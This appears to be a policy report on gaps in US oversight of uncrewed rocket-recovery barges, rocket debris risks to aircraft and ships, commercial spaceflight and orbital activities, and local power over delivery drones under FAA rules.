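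The Secretary may also require one or more credentialed merchant mariners to supervise each vessel at all times. Their credentials must satisfy the Coast Guard, and they must take due care for safe navigation, including avoiding collisions, but nothing in the section requires them to be on board. Supervision is the best safeguard in the pilot program, but Congress again left the decision to the Secretary by listing it among the things he "may" do.

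Congress limited the waivers. Foreign vessels cannot take part, and the Secretary cannot waive anything in titles 49 and 51 of the U.S. Code, which cover transportation and space. The powers of the Secretary of Transportation do not change. The Coast Guard therefore cannot relax the FAA's conditions for a barge, and a recovery needs the consent of both agencies.

The Secretary also cannot waive regulations that arise under international conventions, and the international rules for preventing collisions require a lookout. Lawyers have argued for years over whether a ship with nobody aboard can comply, for example by having a mariner on another vessel watch through cameras. If it cannot, section 11504 does not excuse the violation. This would matter most to the owner after an accident, because under the Pennsylvania Rule in American maritime law, a court presumes that a ship was at fault if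 it was violating a navigation statute when it collided. Pribyl wrote in 2021 that no court had yet applied the rule to a fully autonomous ship.

The pilot can last up to five years, and the department had 180 days from enactment to begin it. If it met that deadline, the pilot must end by June 2028. The department must brief three congressional committees every quarter and send them a final report within 180 days of the pilot's end. When Von Ah testified in December 2025, the pilot was running, and the Coast Guard's internal council on autonomous vessels was collecting data from it.

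### Safety zones and foreign ships

Near the shore, the Coast Guard can keep ships away from a rocket. Its *Safety Zones; Rocket Launches in the Gulf of America and South Bay*, published in May 2026, created two permanent zones off the launch site at Boca Chica, Texas. No person or vessel may be inside them during a scheduled launch without permission. Off Cape Canaveral, the Coast Guard had kept a standing safety zone since 2009. It proposed a more flexible replacement in *Regulated Navigation Area; Offshore, Cape Canaveral, Florida* because rockets had changed, launches had become more frequent and companies had new ways of recovering rocket parts.

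The replacement ends at the edge of the territorial sea, 12 nautical miles out. Beyond that, the Coast Guard's powers shrink with distance, and the older statutes that allow safety zones there cover other industries, one dealing with seabed resource extraction and another mainly with offshore oil terminals. Congress added a power to set safety zones for rockets in section 8343 of the defence act that became law in January 2021. govinfo's *§ 70034. Regulations*, the official printing, gives the original text.

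Section 8343 required the Coast Guard to run a two-year pilot of safety zones for "special activities" in the EEZ. These are offshore energy projects and space activities, including launch and reentry, by US citizens. The term "US citizens" here includes companies eligible to own American ships, so a foreign company's landing would not qualify. Most of the section lists the records the Coast Guard had to keep: how many zones it set up, whether an individual, an organisation or a government body had asked for each, and how many boats and patrol hours it spent on them. After the pilot, it had to advise Congress whether to extend the power or make it permanent.

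Conner's remark that nobody had used this power for a space mission no longer holds. From January 2023 the U.S. Coast Guard had safety zones ready off five places in Florida for returning spacecraft. That March it added one for the first flight of Relativity Space's Terran 1, which officials thought riskier than usual because the rocket was untried. The new zone, set out in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Safety Zone; Atlantic Ocean, Cape Canaveral Offshore Launch Area, FL* (2023), covered about 650 square miles of the EEZ and began where the permanent area ends.

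American vessels needed permission to enter the 650 square miles under the rocket's path, but the Coast Guard only "encouraged" foreign vessels to stay out. A foreign freighter could therefore cross the area without breaking the rule, while an American fishing boat that did the same without permission faced penalties. A launch can be delayed until such a ship leaves, but the ship may also arrive in the last few minutes before a landing, when the booster is already falling and can't be delayed.

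Foreign crews have their own reasons to avoid a falling rocket, and a binding rule alone does not keep boats away. According to Pribyl, local boaters largely ignored the safety zone for the splashdown of a SpaceX Dragon capsule. The FAA also regulates the launch company through its licence. The hazard to foreign ships is therefore partly controlled, but the only agency that patrols the water has no clear power over those ships.

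The first pilot ended on 4 February 2024, according to a U.S. Coast Guard rule for splashdown zones in the Gulf. Congress revived it on 18 December 2025 through section 7321 of the Coast Guard Authorization Act of 2025. Counsel Stack's *46 U.S.C. § 70034*, which prints the current text and its amendments, lists no extension in between. So for more than 22 months, the pilot gave the Coast Guard no power to close these waters even to American ships.

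The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Division G*, an official summary of the act, describes section 7321 as providing seven years of authority. The enacted text authorises the pilot for fiscal years 2026 to 2032, so the pilot runs to the end of September 2032. The drafters deleted "2-year" and added the list of years. They left the definitions and bookkeeping unchanged and added nothing about foreign ships.

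Given that silence, an official could argue that a safety zone in the EEZ keeps everyone out, as an ordinary one close to shore does, because Congress gave "safety zone" its ordinary regulatory meaning. OMB.report's *1625-0020 Stat/Authority* reproduces the opening words of a neighbouring statute, which exempts foreign ships from American port-safety law only if they pass through the territorial sea or an international strait without calling at an American port. That statute does not mention the EEZ.

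The Coast Guard did not read section 8343 that way in 2023, and Congress renewed the same words two years later without correcting that interpretation. The better reading is that foreign ships are still not bound. The National Academies concluded that Congress could not remove this limit by changing American law, because international law also governs what a coastal state may do to foreign ships. Pribyl added that Washington might not want to try, because if the United States closed parts of its EEZ to foreign ships, other countries could cite the precedent to close parts of theirs, and the US government has long opposed such claims. Closing a *no power* gap usually requires legislation, but closing this one probably requires an international agreement.

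### Do the existing powers mostly suffice?

There is a good case that existing laws are adequate. The Coast Guard approved MARMAC 300 quickly under laws not written with rockets in mind. Its officials told GAO that local Captains of the Port had received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024, and that the Captains had the authority to manage the operations and their risks. The National Academies found enough authority for nearly all of the 30-odd actions it examined, and thought that money, staff and leadership might matter even more.

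The National Academies also saw a danger in asking Congress to clarify every power. In cybersecurity, for example, some of the Coast Guard's statutes mention cyberattacks and others do not. If Congress keeps amending old statutes to name each new risk, courts may come to expect it and rule that the Coast Guard has no power over any risk Congress has not named. One remedy it suggested was for Congress to state that the Coast Guard's general powers extend to new and unforeseen risks. The same argument applies to rockets, because a special section for each new machine could weaken the general authority that let inspectors handle the first barge.

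The 48 requests are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from companies that thought it worth asking under the present rules, and the crewing laws may have deterred others. The assessment of the requests also came from the Coast Guard itself. Companies have complained that officers at different ports treat similar proposals differently, and headquarters is working on a common method of assessing risk. Neither the number of requests nor the speed of the barge's approval is relevant to foreign ships in the EEZ, where local skill cannot overcome the legal limit.

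Von Ah described three other countries where regulators may waive crewing rules. Canada can exempt small, highly autonomous ships from requirements such as an onboard lookout. Under its 2022 policy, an uncrewed small ship must broadcast a distinctive signal, its operator must tell the Canadian Coast Guard before it sails, and a qualified person must be on duty at a remote-control centre at all times. In Norway, one shipowner reported that the authorities had let it cut a crew from five to three after successful tests. Britain has allowed remote operation of commercial vessels under 24 metres since December 2023, and in August 2024 it let autonomous craft under 2.5 metres operate without certification.

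MARMAC 300 is about 91 metres long, so the British rules for small craft would not apply to it. Larger ships in Britain need a separate set of exemptions for each vessel and voyage, and the work involved increases with the ship's size and autonomy. The Coast Guard did something similar in 2014, but British officials have explicit ways to grant exemptions.

Coast Guard officials told GAO that they did not intend to amend domestic regulations for autonomous ships until the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had finished its own. The IMO has now adopted a first version, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) reported that it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory code.

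The IMO's new safety code for autonomous ships covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even those with a crew aboard, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which was based on an advanced draft. The shipping news site gCaptain pointed out that the code applies only to cargo ships for now. Governments will next gather experience with it during a trial period, which the IMO planned to begin designing in December 2026. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, a mandatory code is due to be adopted by 1 July 2030 and to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

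The code will probably do little directly for rocket recovery, because it is meant for cargo ships on international voyages, and a landing barge usually leaves from an American port and returns to one. The code also sets goals that each country must decide how to meet within its own law. Von Ah warned that in the United States, this means within the crewing statutes. Even if the code became mandatory, Congress would still have to decide how those statutes apply to uncrewed vessels, which it has so far done only for rocket barges.

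Congress has since made another narrow exception. Section 7331 of the 2025 act set up a two-year pilot for small uncrewed craft that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and ocean agency, owns or uses for its surveys. According to the House committee's summary, these craft are generally free from vessel rules that NOAA decides would harm its collection of weather and ocean data. Section 11504 lets the Coast Guard choose which of its own rules to relax, whereas section 7331 lets an operator make that choice about safety rules that the Coast Guard normally enforces. The same act gives NOAA a permanent seat on the Coast Guard's council for autonomous vessels.

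The Coast Guard's waivers for uncrewed landing barges will expire by June 2028 if the recovery pilot program began on schedule. That is about three and a half years before the International Maritime Organization's mandatory code for autonomous ships is due. Unless Congress extends the waivers, barge owners will go back to relying on agreements with local inspectors. The safety zones in the exclusive economic zone will last more than four years longer than the waivers, so the Coast Guard could still order American ships away from a barge after losing its clearest authority to let that barge sail without a crew.

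## Which risks of launch, reentry and work in orbit does no agency fully cover?

When a rocket breaks up, its pieces can fall across hundreds of miles, and over much of the ocean the FAA has no emergency zone to clear aircraft out of the way. People on board a rocket have less protection than those below, because Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from making most rules for their safety. No agency clearly licenses new kinds of work in orbit, such as refuelling another company's satellite.

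### Debris over the ocean

The FAA uses two kinds of zone to keep aircraft away from rockets. Controllers clear an *aircraft hazard area* before a launch or reentry begins. Officials also map a *debris response area* in advance, but they close it only if the vehicle breaks up. This keeps more airspace open, but it works only if somebody notices the failure and warns every pilot in the zone within minutes.

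In early 2025 SpaceX twice lost the upper stage of Starship, its 400-foot test rocket, on the way up from Texas. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reconstructed both losses from flight-tracking data, agency documents and air traffic control recordings.

| | Flight 7, 16 January 2025 | Flight 8, 6 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When pilots learned where debris might fall | After the explosion | 1 hour 40 minutes before liftoff |
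| Aircraft in the zones at the breakup | At least 11 | At least 5 |
| How long the zones stayed closed | About 86 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Reported debris | Beaches and roads in Turks and Caicos; one damaged car | The Bahamas, at places the FAA did not disclose |

Neither breakup injured anyone. According to FAA documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal and summarised by Daleo in *SpaceX Waited to Alert FAA About Starship Explosion*, the FAA closed the zones for Flight 7 about four minutes after the rocket stopped sending data. SpaceX took about 15 minutes to notify the agency, and some controllers first heard of the explosion from pilots who could see it.

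Part of the danger came from the closure itself. Aircraft circled outside the zone until some ran low on fuel. The pilot of an Iberia flight from Madrid, with 283 people aboard, told a controller that he could not wait, and the controller replied that he would cross the zone at his own risk. The pilot declared an emergency and landed safely in Puerto Rico. He had to decide whether the debris was still dangerous, although he knew less about it than SpaceX or the FAA did. According to Gizmodo's *Starship Debris Came Closer to Airplanes Than SpaceX Admits* (2025), the Journal's documents described an "extreme safety risk" to three aircraft carrying about 450 people. Two other aircraft came so close together that a controller had to intervene.

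Officials also had trouble knowing when the danger had passed. A SpaceX executive later said that the Flight 7 debris took "hours" to reach the ground, although the FAA had reopened the airspace after 86 minutes. On Flight 8, the FAA reopened it after the U.S. Space Force reported that all the debris was down. The Space Force told ProPublica that it had not tracked the debris in real time and had relied partly on computer models.

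The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, says the FAA activated its response areas within the required six and a half minutes on only one of four Starship flights that needed them (Astronomy, *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft*, 2026). That count is hard to reconcile with the four minutes reported for Flight 7 and the less than two minutes that ProPublica found for Flight 8, both within the limit. The union may have started timing at a different moment.

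For Flight 9, in May 2025, the FAA closed far more airspace in advance, after British officials worried about their Caribbean territories had asked for precautions. The hazard area grew from about 885 nautical miles to 1,600, and the FAA kept the launch out of peak hours. The closures were expected to delay more than 175 flights by an average of 40 minutes. The booster blew up over the Gulf, but this time the agency had to divert only one aircraft and hold one other.

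ProPublica's main criticism is that the FAA accepted a risk to airline passengers when it licensed an experimental rocket over busy airspace, and then allowed Flight 8 without suspending the licence or waiting for the Flight 7 investigation to finish. The FAA replied that it limits the number of aircraft exposed, which makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable". Kelvin Coleman, who ran its commercial space office at the time, said the risk had stayed within regulatory limits. SpaceX said that no aircraft had been at risk and that all debris had fallen inside the planned response areas.

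The FAA later told pilots that past debris had fallen "within or near" those areas, which conflicts with SpaceX's statement about the debris. Neither the company nor the agency has published the landing points. Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained SpaceX's report on Flight 7 for *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, but the FAA had withheld the information that would show where the pieces fell.

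Most of this dispute concerns a weak control rather than a gap, because the FAA considered the hazard and judged it acceptable. The regulatory gap lies farther out to sea, and the agency acknowledged it on 8 January 2026 in safety alert SAFO 26001. In a one-line note, the FAA's *Airspace Management Considerations for Space Launch Activities* states that the agency does not issue debris response areas in oceanic airspace or where there is no radar.

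The FAA gave no reason, but the lack of radar is probably the main one. Over most of the ocean, controllers keep aircraft apart by their reported positions, so they know less precisely which aircraft are under the debris. They would still broadcast a warning, and a hazard area can still keep aircraft away from dangers that planners foresaw. For an unplanned breakup, the FAA told pilots to be more alert, carry enough fuel and choose alternative airports. This advice is voluntary, and the union's president said that trained pilots already followed most of it. ProPublica reported that, of about 245 alerts in two decades, this was the first to address the danger rockets pose to aircraft.

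Under the five-part test, the hazard is known, and the FAA has both the power and the duty to protect the public because its licence covers the rocket wherever it flies. Over the ocean, however, it does not close the airspace because it lacks timely information. This gap remains even though the FAA both licenses the rocket and directs the aircraft. The FAA also has a legal duty to promote the space industry, which the pilots' union calls a "direct conflict of interest".

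Ships get less help than aircraft after a breakup. FAA licensing rules require a launch company to arrange a notice to mariners with the Coast Guard or another maritime authority before the flight. But accounts of the two Starship breakups describe radio warnings to pilots and none to ships, even though passengers on Disney and Royal Caribbean cruise ships filmed the debris. A ship traveling at 20 knots covers only five nautical miles in 15 minutes, so its crew could do little more than send people indoors.

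The Coast Guard's power to set safety zones for rockets in the exclusive economic zone had also lapsed at the time of both breakups, and it would not have covered the waters around Turks and Caicos anyway. In September 2026 the FAA finished reviewing SpaceX's request for larger emergency landing areas in the Pacific. The FAA's *Notice of Availability on the Final Tiered Environmental Assessment* (2026) lists the Coast Guard as a cooperating agency but describes only airspace closures.

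### The people on board

In 2004 Congress gave the FAA authority over the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft during launch and reentry, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. Congress has extended this "learning period" several times, most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

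Until then, passengers fly by informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the risks, the vehicle's safety record and its lack of government certification. They also sign a waiver of claims. The FAA may still set rules for the crew, because a crew's mistakes can hurt people on the ground. It also may, but need not, restrict a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. When a Virgin Galactic test flight crashed in 2014, killing one pilot and injuring another, the FAA made no new rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) notes that accident investigators had not recommended one.

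Supporters of the ban argue that the industry is too young for regulators to write good rules, and that early rules would burden companies that are still learning. In April 2025, an advisory committee of industry representatives and specialists found no "urgent need" for a new framework. Industry advisers have also warned that new rulemaking could draw staff away from launch licensing. Companies already have a strong reason to avoid accidents, because a death could scare away customers. There is also a moral difference between passengers who accept a risk and airline travellers who happen to be under a falling rocket.

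Opponents reply that the extra time has not produced the voluntary safety standards Congress wanted from companies. In 2024 GAO called the companies' progress slow. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation the FAA hired for an independent assessment, found that firms may avoid sharing accident data for fear of helping competitors. In 2023 it recommended that Congress let the ban expire. The FAA said the same year that it and the industry were ready for a new framework.

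RAND's recommendation deserves more weight than the industry's or the FAA's, because the industry would bear the cost of the rules and the FAA would gain power from them. Consent is also a weak safeguard when nobody can estimate the risk well. By May 2025, one of 36 commercial suborbital flights with people aboard had failed catastrophically, a rate of 2.78%, but that is far too few flights for a reliable figure. NASA requires a company flying its astronauts to show that the estimated chance of losing the crew is no higher than 1 in 270, but no such threshold applies to private passengers.

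Here the five-part test fails on power because Congress chose to ban rules. Congress is clearly responsible for the gap, and the ban has an end date, but Congress keeps extending it. Even if the ban ends on time, rules will take years. The FAA estimated in 2023 that it would need about five years from first consulting industry to a final rule. A fatal accident before then could push officials into writing rules in haste, which both sides have reason to avoid.

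### Work in orbit

The FAA's authority stops after launch and resumes at reentry, so the end of the ban would not give it power over a private space station. No single agency regulates everything a company does in orbit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses a spacecraft's radio and attaches rules on space debris. The Office of Space Commerce, in the Commerce Department, licenses remote sensing (observing Earth from space). The FAA reviews payloads before they launch.

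The Office of Space Commerce wrote in its *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) that much manufacturing and computing in orbit, satellite servicing, work on the Moon and private stations fall outside existing powers. Yet Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. The United States has accepted that duty, but Congress has not clearly assigned it to any agency.

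When a company sends a craft to refuel an old satellite, the riskiest step is the approach, where a collision could scatter fragments through an orbit that others use. No agency has clear authority to approve or forbid that approach. The FAA checks that the launch will not endanger the public, and the FCC approves the craft's radio and disposal plan.

The Biden administration sent Congress a bill in December 2023 that would have widened the FAA's powers over human spaceflight, but Congress did not enact it. The Trump administration has tried to act without new legislation. Under the March 2026 proposal, a company could volunteer for a Space Commerce Certification, with one application that all the interested agencies would review together. The office would have 120 days to decide, or 180 if agencies disagreed, and would have to approve the mission unless it found one of four grounds for refusal:

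- the company is unlikely to keep its commitments
- the mission could harm national security
- it could breach international obligations or damage foreign relations
- it could create unacceptable danger to space operations or the public

An agency that objected would have to show that the risk was specific and compelling, that its proposed condition would work, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. Disputes that cabinet secretaries could not settle would go to the president. This process gives agencies a way to resolve disagreements, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants more caution. After approval, supervision could consist of little more than the company periodically stating that it was complying.

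The Office of Space Commerce opened a certification pilot in August 2026 and had chosen four participants by November, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*. The office's *Call For Interest* (2026) states that a certificate has no direct legal effect on its own and that participants must still meet every FAA and FCC licensing requirement. The two agencies decide whether to consider the certificate.

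The FCC and FAA may later rely more on the certification process. The FCC could waive its debris rules for a company that held a certificate, and make compliance with the certificate a condition of the radio licence so that the FCC could enforce it. The FAA could accept the joint review in place of its own checks on national security and foreign policy, while still judging whether a launch was safe for the public.

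For the refuelling craft, the pilot scheme would involve more officials before launch and might improve the plan, but it would not let the Office of Space Commerce stop the approach. Participation is voluntary, so a company could skip the scheme and use the ordinary FAA and FCC process. The proposal was mainly meant to give companies certainty, and it may do that without closing the gap in control.

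### Spent rocket stages

Doubts about legal power have also delayed a rule for the upper stages that rockets leave in orbit. The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) proposed that companies remove them in one of several ways, such as steering them into a remote ocean, moving them to a disposal orbit or letting them fall naturally within 25 years. On 15 January 2026, a week after warning pilots about falling debris, the agency withdrew the proposal.

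In *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026), the FAA said it needed to study 40 public comments further. Seven of the comments questioned its authority and six dealt with cost. The agency can still propose another rule.

Ewan Wright, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, told ProPublica that US companies abandoned 41 upper stages in orbit over three years. He and his colleagues estimated a 20% to 29% chance that debris from a returning rocket would kill at least one bystander within a decade. SpaceX responded that it left 13 of 134 Falcon 9 upper stages in orbit in 2024 and three of 165 in 2025. This large improvement suggests that most stages can come down safely at a cost the company will accept. But SpaceX's effort is voluntary, and the withdrawn rule would also have applied to its competitors.

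### More than 1,000 flights a year

The FAA licensed more than 200 launches and reentries in fiscal year 2025, up from 146 the year before. In the National Space Transportation Policy of 20 August 2026, the White House said it expected more than 1,000 a year by 2030. The Department of Transportation expects 10,000 by 2035, according to *U.S. Space Dominance*, a law firm's analysis of the policy (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026).

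Closing large areas of airspace for every risky flight will become harder at that pace. During Flight 8, the FAA put 40 aircraft in holding patterns and delayed 171 departures by an average of 28 minutes. Starship boosters have also kept failing. The aviation magazine FLYING reported that the FAA again activated a response area and delayed flights in May 2026. *SpaceX Starship on track to land at Texas base* (Barker, 2026) reports that another booster exploded on splashdown in November. The new policy directs the Department of Transportation to designate "priority airspace" for important launch corridors. That could separate rockets from aircraft more reliably, but airlines would probably have to fly around the corridors more often.

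The FAA also limits risk flight by flight, allowing no more than one expected casualty per 10,000 operations. This does not cap the total risk from all flights. If every flight reached the limit, 1,000 flights a year would produce one expected casualty every ten years, and 10,000 would produce one every year, though most flights probably carry much less risk. The FAA had set up a panel to reconsider the risks of debris, but Daleo reported that the agency unexpectedly suspended it.

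## What can a town do about the drones that fly over it?

A town can decide where drones take off and land, and it can punish people who use them to spy on or harass residents. It generally cannot set drones' routes or altitudes, because the FAA has exclusive power over aviation safety and the efficient use of the airspace.

### A division by purpose

The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023) explains this division, stating that the agency has exclusive jurisdiction over "certain regulatory fields, not over certain airspace". Towns therefore do not take over regulation below a certain height. Whether a local rule is valid depends on its aim and on how much it interferes with drone flights.

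If a town bans low drone flights over a school to protect children from falling drones, federal law overrides the ban because the town is regulating aviation safety. The ban is more likely to survive if its purpose is to keep cameras away from the children and drones can still cross at a higher altitude. A privacy ban over an entire city would very likely fail because it would close all the airspace above the city.

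The FAA also says local governments may not require pilot licences, safety training or geofencing (software that keeps a drone out of a set area), create drone "highways", or sell air rights above roads. Zoning, laws against voyeurism and trespass, and rules on where an operator may stand are likely to be allowed, as are limits on flights so low that they substantially interfere with a landowner's use of the property. By 2023 at least 44 states had passed some kind of drone law.

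Delivery companies have extra protection. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states and towns from enforcing laws that relate to the prices, routes or services of a carrier with federal authority to provide interstate transport. A rule that a town can enforce against a hobbyist may therefore be unenforceable against a delivery company.

Towns cannot get around these limits by copying FAA rules into their own codes, because federal law overrides even identical local safety rules. The FAA also cannot delegate its formal enforcement powers to local police. An officer who sees a drone break a flight rule can collect evidence and send it to the FAA, or enforce a general state law, such as one against reckless endangerment.

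### Newton's ordinance

The best-known test of local power came from Newton, Massachusetts. In December 2016 its council passed a drone ordinance, mainly to protect residents' privacy. First offenders got a warning and repeat offenders a $50 fine. Michael Singer, a resident and FAA-certified drone pilot, challenged four provisions, and Judge William Young struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017).

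| Newton's rule | Why it fell |
|---|---|
| Owners must register their drones with the city clerk | The FAA had declared federal registration exclusive, and Newton had not obtained its approval |
| No flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission | Together with the next rule, it amounted to a ban on drones in the city |
| No flights over city property without the city's permission | It applied at every height, and so reached into navigable airspace |
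| No flights beyond the operator's sight | The FAA already had a rule on this and a process for waiving it |

Newton's second rule required the landowner's permission for any flight below 400 feet. Because FAA rules generally keep small drones under that height, a pilot without permission had almost nowhere to fly.

Singer also argued that federal law bars all local drone rules. Young rejected that, citing the FAA's own statement that state or local law may be the best way to handle some matters, such as privacy. He ruled instead that the four provisions conflicted with federal rules and with Congress's aim of bringing drones into the national airspace. The rest of the ordinance, including a ban on using drones for surveillance, stayed in force, and he noted that Newton could redraft the provisions he had struck down.

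The decision has a narrow reach. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, pointed out that Young did not decide how close to the ground the national airspace extends. Newton appealed but then asked for the case to be dismissed, according to Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drones. So no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other courts need not follow it.

The FAA's position has also changed since then. Young deferred to a 2015 version of the fact sheet, which recommended that towns consult the agency about certain drone rules. Some readers took this to mean that the FAA was willing to share authority over flight. In the 2023 version, the FAA rejected that reading and said it did not contemplate "co-regulation" of safety or airspace. But it became more lenient on registration, and now thinks a purely administrative requirement would probably stand.

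Newton's registration rule might therefore hold up better in court today. The city's ban on interfering with crewed aircraft, which Singer never challenged, might hold up worse because it is a safety rule. Neither outcome is certain, since a fact sheet gives an agency's view of the law and is not a regulation.

### One delivery drone, five problems

When a drone leaves a company's hub in one town and drops a parcel in the next, residents along the way might have five different complaints.

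| Problem | Who may act | Who does |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | FAA, on the sound the aircraft makes; the town, on where the hub goes | Mostly the company, once flights have begun |
| Privacy | States and towns, through laws on trespass, voyeurism and surveillance | Police or a court, if someone can identify the drone |
| Launch site | The town where the hub stands, through zoning | The same town; its neighbours have no vote |
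| Crash in a garden | FAA and federal accident investigators; police; courts, for damages | FAA and the investigators |
| Unidentified drone at night | Police, FAA and federal security agencies | Whoever can match its signal to an owner |

The most prominent dispute has been over noise. Richardson, Texas, a Dallas suburb, is near a large Amazon distribution centre. *It’s raining boxes* (The Straits Times, September 2026), reprinted from The New York Times, described a family in a backyard pool hearing a high-pitched hum like a mosquito's, and neighbourhoods living with the sound of dozens of drones. *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas* (Schlosser, 2026) described residents as bearing the brunt of the service's expansion.

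The claim in the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon's delivery drones are annoying an entire Texas neighborhood* that residents can do nothing is only slightly too strong. The FAA regulates aircraft noise at its source, meaning the sound a given machine makes, but a drone that is acceptable on one flight may be hard to live with on the fortieth flight of the day. A council that tried to limit the number of flights over a street would be regulating a carrier's routes and services. A council can refuse a site for a new hub, but zoning is a poor tool against one that is already open.

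A night curfew might not work either. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), a case Young relied on, the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on night-time jet take-offs. A town that owns the land under a hub is probably in a stronger position, because it can negotiate operating hours in the lease.

Zoning also gives the decision to only one affected town. TechSpot reported that Amazon's drones serve a 7.5-mile area around the distribution centre. If that is a radius, one hub can cover about 177 square miles, roughly six times the area of Richardson. The host town gets the jobs and tax revenue, while much of the noise falls on neighbours who have no say over the site. Buzbee described the same mismatch for urban sprawl.

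Residents may not know whom to blame. In November 2026 a Houston news site held Amazon responsible for drones over Spring, Texas. According to DroneXL's *Amazon Blamed for Drone Noise in Spring. Walmart's Wing Flies There* (2026), Amazon's listed hub was 30 miles away, while Wing, a rival delivery company, used a Walmart store five miles away. Amazon also had an unannounced hub less than seven miles away that the FAA had reviewed. A resident with a noise complaint will probably make the same mistake as the news site.

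Towns can act on privacy, which the FAA mostly leaves to them. In *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), the two civil liberties groups counted about 20 states with consumer privacy laws, but these rely on notice and consent, which mean little to someone in a garden under a passing camera. The groups want operators to publish an assessment of what each drone records and who can see it, and to collect only what the flight requires. A delivery drone needs some images to avoid a washing line, but the company doesn't need to keep them.

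Accidents get a clearer response. In November 2026, an Amazon drone crashed into a garage in Huntington Woods, Michigan, after delivering shampoo, according to IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026). The FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, both opened investigations, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. The owner of a damaged garage can also sue under ordinary state law, but neither the owner nor the town can ground the fleet.

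Other mishaps are too small to prompt a federal investigation. KTRH's *Delivery Mishaps and Noise Complaints are Mounting Over Amazon's Drone Delivery Service* (2026) mentions a woman in Richmond, Texas, whose first drone delivery landed in her pool. These reports cover single events, and none gives a rate of crashes or complaints per flight. A council deciding whether to welcome a hub therefore has little to go on except the company's assurances and the anger of people who live near hubs.

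The FAA's main tool for identifying an unknown drone is Remote ID, which requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number and their position while flying. Government Technology compared it to a digital licence plate. The number identifies the owner only to someone who can look it up. An executive order of June 2025 called for giving police real-time data on drones in their area, including who owns them and where they took off. The White House (2025) also told federal departments to let local agencies spend grants on equipment that detects and tracks drones.

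Members of the public have less access. The ACLU and EPIC argued that identifying a nearby drone should be as easy as opening a free phone app, and that the drone's identification signal should reach at least as far as its cameras can usefully see. They also want people to be able to see who operates the drone and why it is flying. This information would help with the noise complaints in Spring as much as with privacy.

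### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Under the FAA's 2016 rules, known as Part 107, an operator or a designated observer must be able to see the drone throughout its flight. Companies that want to fly farther need individual permission. The proposed Part 108 would replace Part 107 for these longer flights and make them routine. The FAA (2025) published the proposal jointly with the Transportation Security Administration on 7 August 2025.

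The proposal covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and fly no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). It would limit them to 87 knots and require operators to register take-off and landing sites in advance (Flying, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*).

There would be two levels of approval. An operating permit would cover smaller, lower-risk operations for eight purposes listed by the FAA, including parcel delivery, farming, recreation and test flights. An operating certificate would cover larger or riskier operations, with closer supervision. Under both, responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, notes that staff would no longer need a traditional pilot's certificate. Each company would have to appoint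 an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights.

The FAA would also hand part of its traffic work to private firms under its proposed Part 146. These "automated data service providers" would plan routes that keep drones apart and check that each drone follows its plan. An operator could hire such a firm or do the work itself, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The ACLU and EPIC objected that the proposal does not open the firms' flight data to the public or restrict how the firms use it. Providers would have to treat users in a "reasonable and non-discriminatory manner", but the groups doubted that anyone could prove a breach, because a firm that blocked a news drone from filming a protest could always cite operational reasons.

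The draft guidance would give police drones automatic priority over private ones. Beyond advantages like this for its own drones, a town would gain almost nothing from Part 108. The two civil liberties groups found no provision for local input, and SkyTrade, a company that writes about the drone market for local governments, concluded that the rule gives them no new authority. The requirement to register launch sites would make drone hubs easier to find, and zoning already applies to them.

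More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments the FAA received dealt with right-of-way, which drew more attention than towns did, according to the agency's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). Drones now have to give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a Part 108 drone would usually have priority over a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position. The exceptions are for aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, and for flights in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas.

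AOPA, which represents private pilots, called this a "radical departure" and blamed it on the cost to drone companies of equipping drones to detect other aircraft. In October 2025, while comments were still arriving, two Amazon drones in Tolleson, Arizona, struck a construction crane, which, like some aircraft, does not broadcast its position.

The proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only near busy airports or over the most densely populated areas. CSIS found this flawed because population density is a good guide to how many people a falling drone might hit, but a poor guide to how many aircraft the drone might meet. Crop-dusting planes, for example, fly low over places where almost nobody lives. CSIS recommended requiring detection equipment wherever drones are likely to encounter aircraft that aren't broadcasting.

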